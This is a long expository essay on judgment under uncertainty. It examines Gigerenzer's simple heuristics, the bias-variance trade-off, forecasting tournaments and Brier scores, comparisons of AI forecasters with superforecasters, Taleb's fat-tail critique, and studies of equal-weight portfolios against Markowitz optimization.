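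Whether take-the-best picks the better site despite stopping so early depends on how much each cue matters. Suppose sales depend on a weighted sum of the cues, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A scores 12 and B scores 11, so take-the-best picks the same site as the full calculation. With these weights the two methods always agree, because each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones. But if the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, A scores 7 and B scores 9, so take-the-best picks the worse site.

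Gigerenzer says that no linear model can predict better than take-the-best when the cue weights decrease exponentially. The decrease has to be steep, however. Weights of 10, 9 and 8.1 also decrease exponentially, but the second and third together outweigh the first. Halving the weight each time is steep enough. Even then, the result only shows that take-the-best can match the correct weighted sum. It can beat a model that uses all the cues only if people make errors in estimating that model's weights.

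### Equal shares

Under the *1/N* rule, an investor divides her money equally among the *N* options available. With £12,000 and four funds, she puts £3,000 in each without looking at past returns.

The standard alternative is Harry Markowitz's mean–variance model, which seeks the highest expected return for a given amount of variation. It needs an average return and a variance for each fund, and a covariance for each pair of funds, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The number of estimates is therefore

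2*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2.

This comes to 14 for four funds and 1,325 for fifty. Neth and Gigerenzer note that Markowitz himself used 1/N instead of his model.

Volz and Gigerenzer expect equal shares to do well when returns are hard to predict, there are many funds and the records are short. With long records from a stable market, Markowitz's model should do better. Equal shares are also a poor choice if the investor has good reason to think one of the funds is a fraud.

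The rule's result also depends on which funds are offered. If three of the four funds hold technology shares, the investor puts three quarters of her money into technology without deciding to. The equally-likely-cases reading of probability has the same difficulty, because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

### A tree with few exits

A *fast-and-frugal tree* sorts cases into classes by asking one question at a time, and every question can end the process. A firm might use this one to decide whether to build a new plant:

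1. Would losing the whole investment bankrupt the firm? If yes, refuse. If no, go on.
2. Has the firm used the technique before? If yes, build. If no, go on.
3. Can the firm try the technique on a small scale first? If yes, build. If no, refuse.

Volz and Gigerenzer point out that such a tree has *n* + 1 exits for *n* yes-or-no questions, while a full tree has 2ⁿ, so the firm's tree has 4 exits instead of 8. Their real example is START, which paramedics use to separate casualties who need treatment immediately from those who can wait. It has up to five checks, so it has 6 exits instead of 32, and a paramedic can often stop after the first or second check.

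The order of the questions matters because later answers can't reverse earlier ones. The first question rules out a ruinous plant however much profit it promises, which may be what the directors want. But the second question lets through a technique that the firm has used before, even if it lost money every time. Where the exits are placed also determines which mistakes are more common. A tree with more early refusals will let through fewer disasters but miss more good plants.

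A tree therefore works best when a few questions separate most cases well and the firm knows which mistake it would rather make. It works badly when the right answer depends on many small considerations combined.

### Why ignoring information can help

The mathematical case for simple rules comes from statistics. Someone who fits a rule to a sample of past cases would have got a slightly different rule from a different sample. Neth and Gigerenzer give the standard breakdown of the average squared error of its predictions:

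prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

*Bias* is how far the average prediction, taken over all the samples the person might have had, is from the truth. *Variance* is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict, so it is the same for every rule.

Suppose true demand for a product averages 20 thousand units. A flexible rule predicts 17 or 23, depending on which of two equally likely samples the firm has. Its predictions average 20, so its bias is 0, but each one misses by 3, so its variance is 9. Leaving out noise, its error is also 9. A simple rule predicts 21 or 23. Its predictions average 22, so it has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Its error is 2² + 1 = 5, which is lower than the flexible rule's despite the bias.

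More data changes the result. If those figures came from 10 past cases, and variance falls in proportion to the number of cases, as it does for a simple average, the errors are:

| Past cases | Flexible rule | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

As the data grows, the flexible rule's error shrinks towards zero, while the simple rule's error never falls below 4 because its bias remains. Neth and Gigerenzer argue that this trade-off favours simple rules in financial markets, where there are plenty of records but few may still be relevant. An investor with 200 months of data may have only as much relevant data as in the top row of the table.

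This also explains 1/N. It has no variance, because it gives the same answer whatever the records contain, but it can have a large bias. Take-the-best is less extreme because it uses the records to order the cues, though it doesn't estimate how much each one matters once the others are known.

People can also benefit from ignorance. Neth and Gigerenzer report that about 60% of a sample of Americans correctly said that Detroit is larger than Milwaukee, compared with 80–90% of British and German people. Many of the Europeans had heard only of Detroit, and could infer that the city they recognised was larger. This works because people are more likely to have heard of large cities than small ones. The same inference would fail for judging which diseases are common in Germany, where most people have heard of cholera but almost nobody catches it.

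### The probabilities behind the simple rules

Bias and variance are averages over possible samples, so they presuppose a probability distribution. But Gigerenzer denies that anyone can meaningfully construct such a distribution under uncertainty. If he is right, his bias-variance explanation of why heuristics work does not apply in the situations where he most recommends them.

Gigerenzer could reply that the person using a rule doesn't need the theory that explains it. A fielder can catch a ball without knowing any physics, by fixing her eye on it and running so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. This reply works for the fielder because balls will fall tomorrow as they did today, but the firm has no such assurance about its shops.

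Suppose demand jumps from 20 to 30. The flexible rule, still predicting 17 or 23, now has an error of 10² + 9 = 109, and the simple rule has an error of 8² + 1 = 65. If demand drops to 10 instead, the flexible rule's error is again 109, but the simple rule's is 12² + 1 = 145. The simple rule does better after the rise and worse after the drop, for reasons unrelated to its simplicity. The formula gives a reason to prefer simple rules when relevant cases are scarce, which is true of much of what Knight called uncertainty, but simplicity gives no general protection against surprises.

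A subjectivist can also accept the whole argument about bias and variance. If she starts from a firm prior, such as the Beta(10, 990) of the earlier example, a small sample barely changes her predictions, so she too accepts some bias in exchange for less variance. An investor who uses 1/N behaves rather like a Bayesian who is almost certain that the funds are alike. The argument therefore counts against models that rely too heavily on small samples, and a Bayesian doesn't have to use one.

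Gigerenzer objects that Bayes's rule requires a stable world, in which the past is a reliable source of priors. He cites Nassim Taleb's turkey, which grows more confident of being fed each time the farmer feeds it. If the turkey starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior, then after 100 days of being fed it assigns a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, to being fed the next day, when it is slaughtered. But a turkey that expected each day to resemble the last would be just as surprised. The turkey lacked knowledge of why farmers keep turkeys, which it could have put into a prior or a simple rule.

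The link between simplicity and low variance is also weaker than it once seemed. *Is Ockham’s razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 review by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, with Gigerenzer among its fifteen co-authors, describes a pattern called *double descent*, in which a model's prediction error can rise and then fall again as it gains parameters. In their example, the data come from a cubic curve. A cubic model and a polynomial of degree 1,000 both predict well, but a polynomial of degree 20 does badly. The largest models probably do well because the fitting procedure steers them towards smooth curves. Dubova and colleagues leave open how well such models predict in entirely new settings, where Gigerenzer's case for simple rules would matter most.

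### Knowing which rule to use

Take-the-best would choose site A and tallying would choose site B, so a firm with both rules still has to decide between them. Gigerenzer's method requires the firm to know how steeply the importance of the cues declines, which it can learn only from records of similar shops. The firm therefore still faces Knight's problem of grouping cases, because it needs a class of similar decisions to know whether it can trust its rule, even though it no longer needs one to get a probability.

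The problem is less serious for decisions that people make often. An experienced retailer may have a good sense of which rules suit her trade, even if she can't state the validities. Shackle's firm has more difficulty, because it builds a new kind of plant once in twenty years and may never find out whether another rule would have done better.

Volz and Gigerenzer think people do judge whether a rule fits. They cite a brain-scanning experiment in which people said either which of two cities was larger or which they recognised. The first task produced extra activity in a part of the frontal cortex that they associate with judging whether recognition is a good guide. But this task also required people to think about size, which could account for some of the difference. People can also be wrong when they judge that a rule fits. How people choose between strategies is still one of the basic questions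 in *Simple Heuristics in the Real World*, a description of current research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Gigerenzer built his programme.

In this programme, how uncertain a decision is depends not only on how predictable the environment is, but also on what the person has experienced, what she can remember and how long she has to decide. This follows from Simon's scissors, and it explains why the same choice of site can be routine for a retailer and baffling for a newcomer. But it also means that the right response to uncertainty is sometimes to learn more or ask someone else. A newcomer to house insurance who finds fires unpredictable needs the insurer's tables more than a heuristic.

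Gigerenzer now presents ecological rationality as the broader theory, covering when to use Bayes's rule as well as when to use a heuristic. That position is more moderate than his remarks about meaningless probabilities suggest, and better. He still faces the same difficulty as everyone else when nobody has imagined the outcome that matters, because no cue can have a known validity for predicting it. Some rules can still help. The first question in the firm's tree is only whether the firm could survive losing its investment, so it guards against failures the directors never thought of, provided those failures cost no more than the plant.

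## Are probabilities for one-off events accurate?

A retailer can test a rule for choosing sites on the shops she already has. A director who gives a new kind of plant a 0.6 chance of success can't test that figure in the same way, because it allows for both success and failure. But researchers can score the probabilities that one person gives to hundreds of unique events, even though many people doubt whether anyone can ever assign probabilities to such events, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) observe.

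### Scoring events that happen once

To check calibration, a researcher takes all the events to which someone gave the same probability and counts how many happened. The events can be unrelated, such as an election in Russia and a nuclear test in North Korea. This applies Knight's idea of pooling one person's judgments.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 50 out of 100 events happen. Ann gives each event a probability of 0.5, so she is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about which ones will happen. Beth gives 50 of the events a probability of 0.8, and 40 of them happen. She gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

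The *Brier score* takes account of both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)².

A forecast of 0.8 gets a score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Beth's average score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and Ann's is 0.25.

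A forecaster who wants a good score should state what she believes. If she believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and says so, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9 or 0.5 instead, she expects a worse score of 0.25.

Scores are comparable only if people answer equally hard questions. If 5% of the events happen, anyone can score 0.0475 by giving every event a probability of 0.05. The best studies therefore give everyone the same questions.

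### Experts and volunteers

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. He collected economic and political predictions from a growing range of experts, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists barely beat chimpanzees throwing darts. The results showed that these experts forecast badly, which suited anyone who distrusted probabilities for political events, but they left open whether other people could do better.

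Tetlock's next study suggested that probabilities for one-off events could be accurate. In 2011, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began sponsoring forecasting tournaments, which Tetlock's team entered as the Good Judgment Project. Volunteers gave probabilities online for questions such as whether China's growth would exceed a certain rate in a given quarter. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams, and some to an hour of training in subjects such as base rates and cognitive biases.

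In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) report that the project's average Brier scores, on more than 400 questions over four years, were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors. These included rival research teams, an official control group and a prediction market where intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded. The project won partly by giving more weight to people with good records and then moving the combined forecast away from 0.5. The second step makes sense because if several people each reach 0.7 from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more than 0.7.

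Each year the project also named the best 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". If they had only been lucky, they should have fallen back to the average the next year. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that they generally stayed ahead of the others.

### How much precision is worth having

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. A number would have avoided the misunderstanding, but many analysts think numbers imply more precision than anyone has.

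Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which 1,832 people had made on 380 questions. They rounded the forecasts to see whether accuracy suffered. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast between 0.67 and 1 became 0.833. Two bins roughly match phrases like "we judge that", three match low, moderate and high confidence, and seven match a scale from "remote" to "almost certain". This is how much worse rounding made the Brier score on the median question:

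| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The percentages for superforecasters are large partly because their original scores were low. Someone who gives a probability of 0.97 to an event that happens scores 0.0009. Rounding the forecast to 0.833 raises the score to 0.028, which is 31 times as high but still very good.

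Seven categories of probability would have been nearly enough for most people. When Friedman and colleagues looked only at forecasts near 0 or 1, rounding to seven categories slightly improved the median score for forecasters as a whole, but worsened the average score. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate at every level of probability, most of all near 0 and 1. Some forecasters therefore seem able to tell 2% from 7%, but this ability is uncommon.

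### Knight's estimates and Shackle's unique decisions

If a probability for a unique event were meaningless, as Kay holds, replacing it with a vaguer one should not have made forecasts less accurate. The rounding study is therefore good evidence against him, at least for questions like IARPA's.

The results count less clearly against Knight, who thought a career was too short for a person's record to be much use in prediction. The Good Judgment Project found lasting differences in ability within a year, because it asked people dozens of questions and soon learned the answers. A manufacturer who makes one large decision a year would need decades to build a similar record. So Knight was too pessimistic about judgment in general, but he may have been right about such manufacturers.

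The forecasting tournaments are evidence against Shackle's claim that probability is irrelevant to events that happen only once. He counted elections and negotiations as crucial experiments, and the tournaments included many such events. Forecasters gave useful probabilities for whether Bashar al-Assad would fall, even though nobody could rerun the Syrian civil war to see how often he did.

His complaint about unfinished lists still stands, because IARPA required every question to be precise enough for a judge to record the answer, so the question writers had already supplied the list of outcomes. A forecaster could give a probability that Assad would lose power by a certain date without imagining how it would happen or what would follow. Forecasters lost no points for failing to foresee an event that no one had thought to ask about. A director, by contrast, has to think of her own questions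 and judge how much each answer would cost the firm.

The question writers also chose events they thought had between a 10% and 90% chance of happening. This was sensible for comparing forecasters, since questions that everyone gets right reveal little about who forecasts better. But it means the tournaments provide little evidence about events with a probability of 1% or less.

### Looking further ahead

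Kay quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. The Good Judgment Project is more relevant to the war than to the price of copper. Its forecasters answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, so its results provide no direct evidence about forecasts over several years.

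Even an ideal forecaster becomes less informative as she looks further ahead. Suppose a party leads the polls by 4 points, and its lead changes each week by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. After *n* weeks, the standard deviation of the total change is 2√*n*. If the probability that the party is still ahead is *p*, a forecaster who knows this expects a Brier score of

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

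| Weeks ahead | Probability of still leading | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

She remains perfectly calibrated, but after two years she does barely better than someone who always says 0.5. Real forecasters will do worse, since they don't know how the lead moves or whether it will keep moving the same way.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people estimated the risks from threats that could destroy humanity by 2100. Some were superforecasters and others were specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years, and had incentives to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were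 more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores short-run forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers so far. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

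AI progress surprised almost everyone. These are the probabilities that each group gave to results that AI systems actually achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

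The forecasters also overestimated some changes. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

The four AI results are weaker evidence of bad calibration than they look, because the same advances in AI probably lay behind all of them. Someone who gave each result a 10% chance would put the chance of all four at 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but at 1 in 10 if they always happened together. When questions share causes, 38 of them may amount to far fewer than 38 independent tests.

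But later forecasts suggest the error was more than bad luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. A good record in one field may therefore not indicate accuracy in another that is changing quickly.

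The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to believe the pessimists. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback is slow and good short-run signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find.

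### Machines as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on the usual kinds of tournament question. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them on ForecastBench, a continuing series of questions about events that have not yet happened. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

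Harford explains that on ForecastBench's index, someone who always says 50% scores 50 and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 and the best AI system scored 68.8, which is much better than guessing but far from knowing the future. A person could also get 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every outcome that then happened.

The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the newer systems answered different ones, which weakens the comparison. The Institute adjusts for difficulty, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago.

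The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat the best bots by an average of 20 points per question on the site's scale. In spring 2026, the lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions, too small to rule out luck. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a lead of 0.26 points in the next round, although the four best individuals were still human.

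Some of the machines' skill may come from prediction markets. On certain ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price, which already reflects many people's judgments. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price they were given. This weakens the case that the machines add much skill of their own on those questions, but not the case for judged probabilities, since the market price is itself a judged probability.

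A director deciding whether to build a plant needs to know how the firm will do if it builds and how it will do if it doesn't. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the director, because firms tend to build plants when demand is already rising, and those that build may do well without the plant being the reason.

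The Institute is using a strategy game called *Freeciv* to measure such effects. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which Shackle's firm can never do with its plant.

### Do good scores say anything about catastrophes?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, thinks that forecasting tournaments measure the wrong thing. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This can be sensible. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, its expected change is 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%. A forecaster could get an excellent Brier score for predicting the market's direction and still lose a lot of money by betting on it.

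The same problem arises with disasters. Let P*ₖ* be the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold *K*. If we count smaller losses as zero, the expected loss is

*K* × P*ₖ* + ∫ P*ₓ* d*x*, taken from *K* upwards.

The first term is what we would expect to lose if every disaster stopped exactly at the threshold. The second term adds the losses beyond the threshold, and its size depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. In a *Pareto distribution*, a common model for extreme losses, P*ₓ* falls in proportion to *x*^−α, so a smaller α makes enormous losses more likely.

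Suppose there is a 2% chance that an epidemic kills more than a million people next year:

| α | Average deaths if the epidemic passes 1 million | Expected deaths next year from such an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 30,000 |
| 1.15 | 7.7 million | 153,000 |
| 0.5, with a maximum of 8 billion | 89 million | 1.8 million |

A forecaster who says 2% gets the same score in every row, although the expected number of deaths in the last row is about 60 times that in the first. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) put α for pandemics below 1, which would make the average infinite if there were no maximum. The world's population sets a maximum, but the average depends heavily on it. Halving the maximum to 4 billion would cut the average in the last row from 89 million to 63 million. Taleb and his co-authors call it a "masquerade"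 to assess such risks through superforecasting tournaments.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never tried to estimate the size of catastrophes. IARPA wanted analysts to give better answers to short-run questions, and it got them. They also argue that nobody can prepare for every imaginable disaster, so even a cautious government must judge which threats are plausible. In their illustration, based on earlier tournament results, a superforecaster who wants to catch half of the real threats must accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster.

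Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president might have done differently in late 2019 if his probability of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. It is a good question, but it assumes that someone could have made that forecast reliably. They concede that their methods may improve forecasts less and less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where the improvement stops. It would also take an extremely long record to tell a good forecast of 1 in 10,000 from a bad one.

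In a further reply, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) go too far in saying that skill at predicting P*ₖ* provides no information about the expected loss beyond *K*. If α stays the same, raising the 2% in the table to 4% doubles every figure in the last column. But they are right that α may change. If epidemics that kill over a million people became rarer but much larger, the expected number of deaths could rise even though the probability fell. They also ask whether refining the estimated probability of a war in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision, and for most decisions it probably would not.

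Whether the probability is enough depends on who bears the loss. If Shackle's firm can lose no more than it owns, it mainly needs to know the chance that the plant will ruin it, because its lenders bear any further loss. A government preparing for an epidemic bears the whole loss, so it needs to know both how likely the epidemic is and how large it could become.

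## Do simple rules predict better than fitted models?

In the existential-risk tournament, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Much of Gigerenzer's argument depends on similar results. In four well-known studies, researchers compared a simple rule with a statistical model fitted to past data, and scored both on new cases. The simple rule predicted as well as the model or better nearly every time, but critics have questioned whether the researchers compared it with the right models.

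### Take-the-best against regression

*How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, 1999) compared take-the-best mainly with *multiple regression*, which predicts from a weighted sum of all the cues, with the weights that best fit the sample. The paper used 20 data sets on subjects ranging from dropout rates in Chicago high schools to the fertility of fish. Each task was to infer which of two cases scored higher, such as which of two schools had more dropouts.

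They used a random half of each data set to rank the cues for take-the-best and to estimate the weights for regression. They then tested the methods on the other half, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. These are the average results:

| Method | Cues used per choice | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
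| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Although regression fitted the old cases best, it was the least accurate method for predicting new ones. Take-the-best got three more pairs in every hundred right than regression did, and it used less than a third as many cues.

Regression was a rather weak benchmark here. Many of the data sets had only a few dozen cases, and ordinary regression has no safeguard against fitting chance patterns in a small sample. The researchers also reduced numerical cues to "yes" or "no", which discarded information that regression could have used.

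Nick Chater and co-authors (2003), in *Fast, Frugal, and Rational*, tested how well take-the-best could judge which of two German cities was larger. They compared it with a neural network, a decision-tree method and methods that compare new cases with remembered examples. Take-the-best still did well, but not noticeably better than the others. Its lead over regression is therefore evidence against ordinary regression on small samples, not against complex methods in general.

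### Simple rules as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love offer an explanation of why simple rules do well. They prove that tallying and take-the-best give the same answers as a Bayesian with infinitely strong prior beliefs about how much the cues matter.

Suppose a firm compares two sites for a shop by calculating

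score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if cue *i* favours site A, −1 if it favours site B, and 0 if the sites are level. The firm picks A if the score is positive. Regression takes the weights *w*ᵢ from the data alone, while a Bayesian also has a prior for them. She may be sure that a nearby station helps sales without knowing how much. She could then express her prior for each weight as the positive half of a bell curve with width η.

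If η is large, the data largely determine the weights. If η is tiny, the data hardly affect them, and the expected value of each weight is close to

η√(2/π).

This is the same for every cue. The weights are all tiny, but only their ratios affect which site she picks. Those ratios are now close to 1, so she is counting cues, which is tallying.

Take-the-best comes from a different prior, under which the model leaves out how the cues overlap. Each cue's weight then depends only on how well that cue predicts by itself, and the firm decides by the most heavily weighted cue on which the sites differ.

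Moderate priors give a range of models between the simple rules and regression. Parpart and co-authors found that these intermediate models predicted best in all their simulations, and concluded that it is better to give some information less weight than to ignore it completely.

A small calculation shows how a compromise can beat both extremes. Suppose a flexible rule has no bias and a variance of 9, as in the earlier example about demand, and a fixed guess is off by 2, so its squared error is 4. If the firm gives the guess a share *s* and the flexible rule the rest, its average squared error is

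9(1 − *s*)² + 4*s*².

This is 9 if the firm uses only the flexible rule and 4 if it uses only the guess, but it falls to about 2.8 if the firm gives the guess a share of 0.69. With twenty times as much data, the flexible rule's variance would be 0.45, and the best share for the guess would be about 0.10.

The firm doesn't know these figures in advance, so it has to choose *s* by trying different values on past cases, just as it needs past cases to rank the cues for take-the-best. A subjectivist can say that the simple rules did well in the 1999 contest because the strong beliefs built into them were roughly true.

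### Equal shares against 14 portfolio models

In *1/N* (2006), an early draft of their well-known paper, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared splitting money equally among assets with 14 portfolio models on seven sets of monthly returns. The models included Markowitz's, Bayesian versions of it, and versions that ban *short selling* (betting that an asset's price will fall). Each month, they calculated each model's portfolio from the previous 120 months of returns.

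The main measure was the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. A higher ratio means more return for the same variation. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N. Markowitz's basic model did particularly badly:

| Data | Equal shares | Markowitz, estimated from past returns | Markowitz, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.188 | 0.079 | 0.385 |
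| National stock markets | 0.128 | −0.072 | 0.209 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.175 | −0.003 | 0.536 |

The last column gives the ratio the model would have achieved with the true averages and covariances for the period. The optimal portfolio was therefore much better than equal shares, but investors could not find it from ten years of data.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with two assets that are really identical. Each has an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. Now suppose an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. Markowitz's model sets the weights in proportion to

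9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

These add up to 0.17, so she should put 1.08/0.17, or 635% of her money, in the first asset and −535% in the second. An error of one percentage point has turned a sensible portfolio into an extreme one. In the data on national markets, the model's weight for American shares ranged from −105,096% to +32,176%.

No sensible investor would follow such advice, so the more cautious models are a better test. When DeMiguel and colleagues ranked the methods by Sharpe ratio across the data sets, three of these models ranked above equal shares, though rarely by a statistically significant margin. All three ignored the estimates of average returns, and one was partly an equal-shares portfolio. Equal shares ranked first on another measure, the average return minus a penalty for variance.

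### Five hundred years of data

How long a record would Markowitz's basic model need to beat equal shares? Suppose the investor knows the variances and covariances, and has to estimate only the average returns. If S* is the best possible Sharpe ratio, S is the ratio for equal shares and *N* is the number of assets, then she needs more than

*N* / (S*² − S²)

months of data. For American shares, DeMiguel and colleagues set S* at 0.15 and S at 0.12. With 25 assets, this gives 25 / (0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months. Having to estimate the covariances as well makes the record longer, especially when S* is high. These are their approximate figures when the investor must estimate everything:

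| Best possible ratio | Ratio for equal shares | Months needed, 25 assets | Months needed, 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

The published version, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), also gives about 3,000 and 6,000 months for the American market. Gigerenzer turns the 6,000 months into a story about investors who must wait 500 years before they can switch to Markowitz's model. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins traces the story to this research and finds that the evidence is less clear-cut.

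The wait depends on how much there is to gain. With the ratios in the top row, it is 50 years instead of 500. In one of the 2006 simulations, equal shares had a ratio of 0.1466 and the best possible portfolio had 0.1477. The wait for Markowitz's model would have been 158,043 months, or more than 13,000 years, but an investor who used equal shares in the meantime would have lost almost nothing.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the models' poor results on estimating returns from short, rolling samples. They built more than 50,000 optimized portfolios from 13 data sets. With longer records, or even with crude but plausible assumptions about returns, the optimized portfolios usually beat equal shares. This is good evidence that optimization can be useful, but a plausible assumption about returns is the investor's judgment, so part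 of the improvement comes from not relying on the fitted averages.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise. In *Markowitz Meets Talmud*, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) combined equal shares with four more sophisticated models and found that the combinations beat equal shares in most cases. Combining them works for the same reason as mixing the flexible rule with the fixed guess. The title refers to the Talmud's advice to keep a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third at hand. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) recommends models that use each asset's volatility but leave out the more numerous estimates of how assets move together. Li, in a working paper from the University of Melbourne, reports that a corrected version of Markowitz's model significantly outperforms equal shares on new data.

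Equal shares are therefore hard to beat with a model estimated entirely from ten years of returns. Models that start closer to equal shares, or use fewer estimates, have a better chance of beating them.

### Which customers will come back?

A shop usually can't tell whether a customer who has stopped buying has left for good. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm used a *hiatus rule*, which counts customers as active if they have bought something in the last nine months. In *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2008), Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared such rules with a statistical model called Pareto/NBD.

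The model assumes that each customer buys at random times, at her own average rate, until she leaves at a random moment. It uses the number of her purchases and the date of the latest one to calculate the probability that she is still a customer. Wübben and von Wangenheim fitted it to the first half of their data and measured how often each method misclassified customers afterwards. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hiatus rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, against 27% for the model, and 17% of the clothing firm's customers, against 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD retailer.

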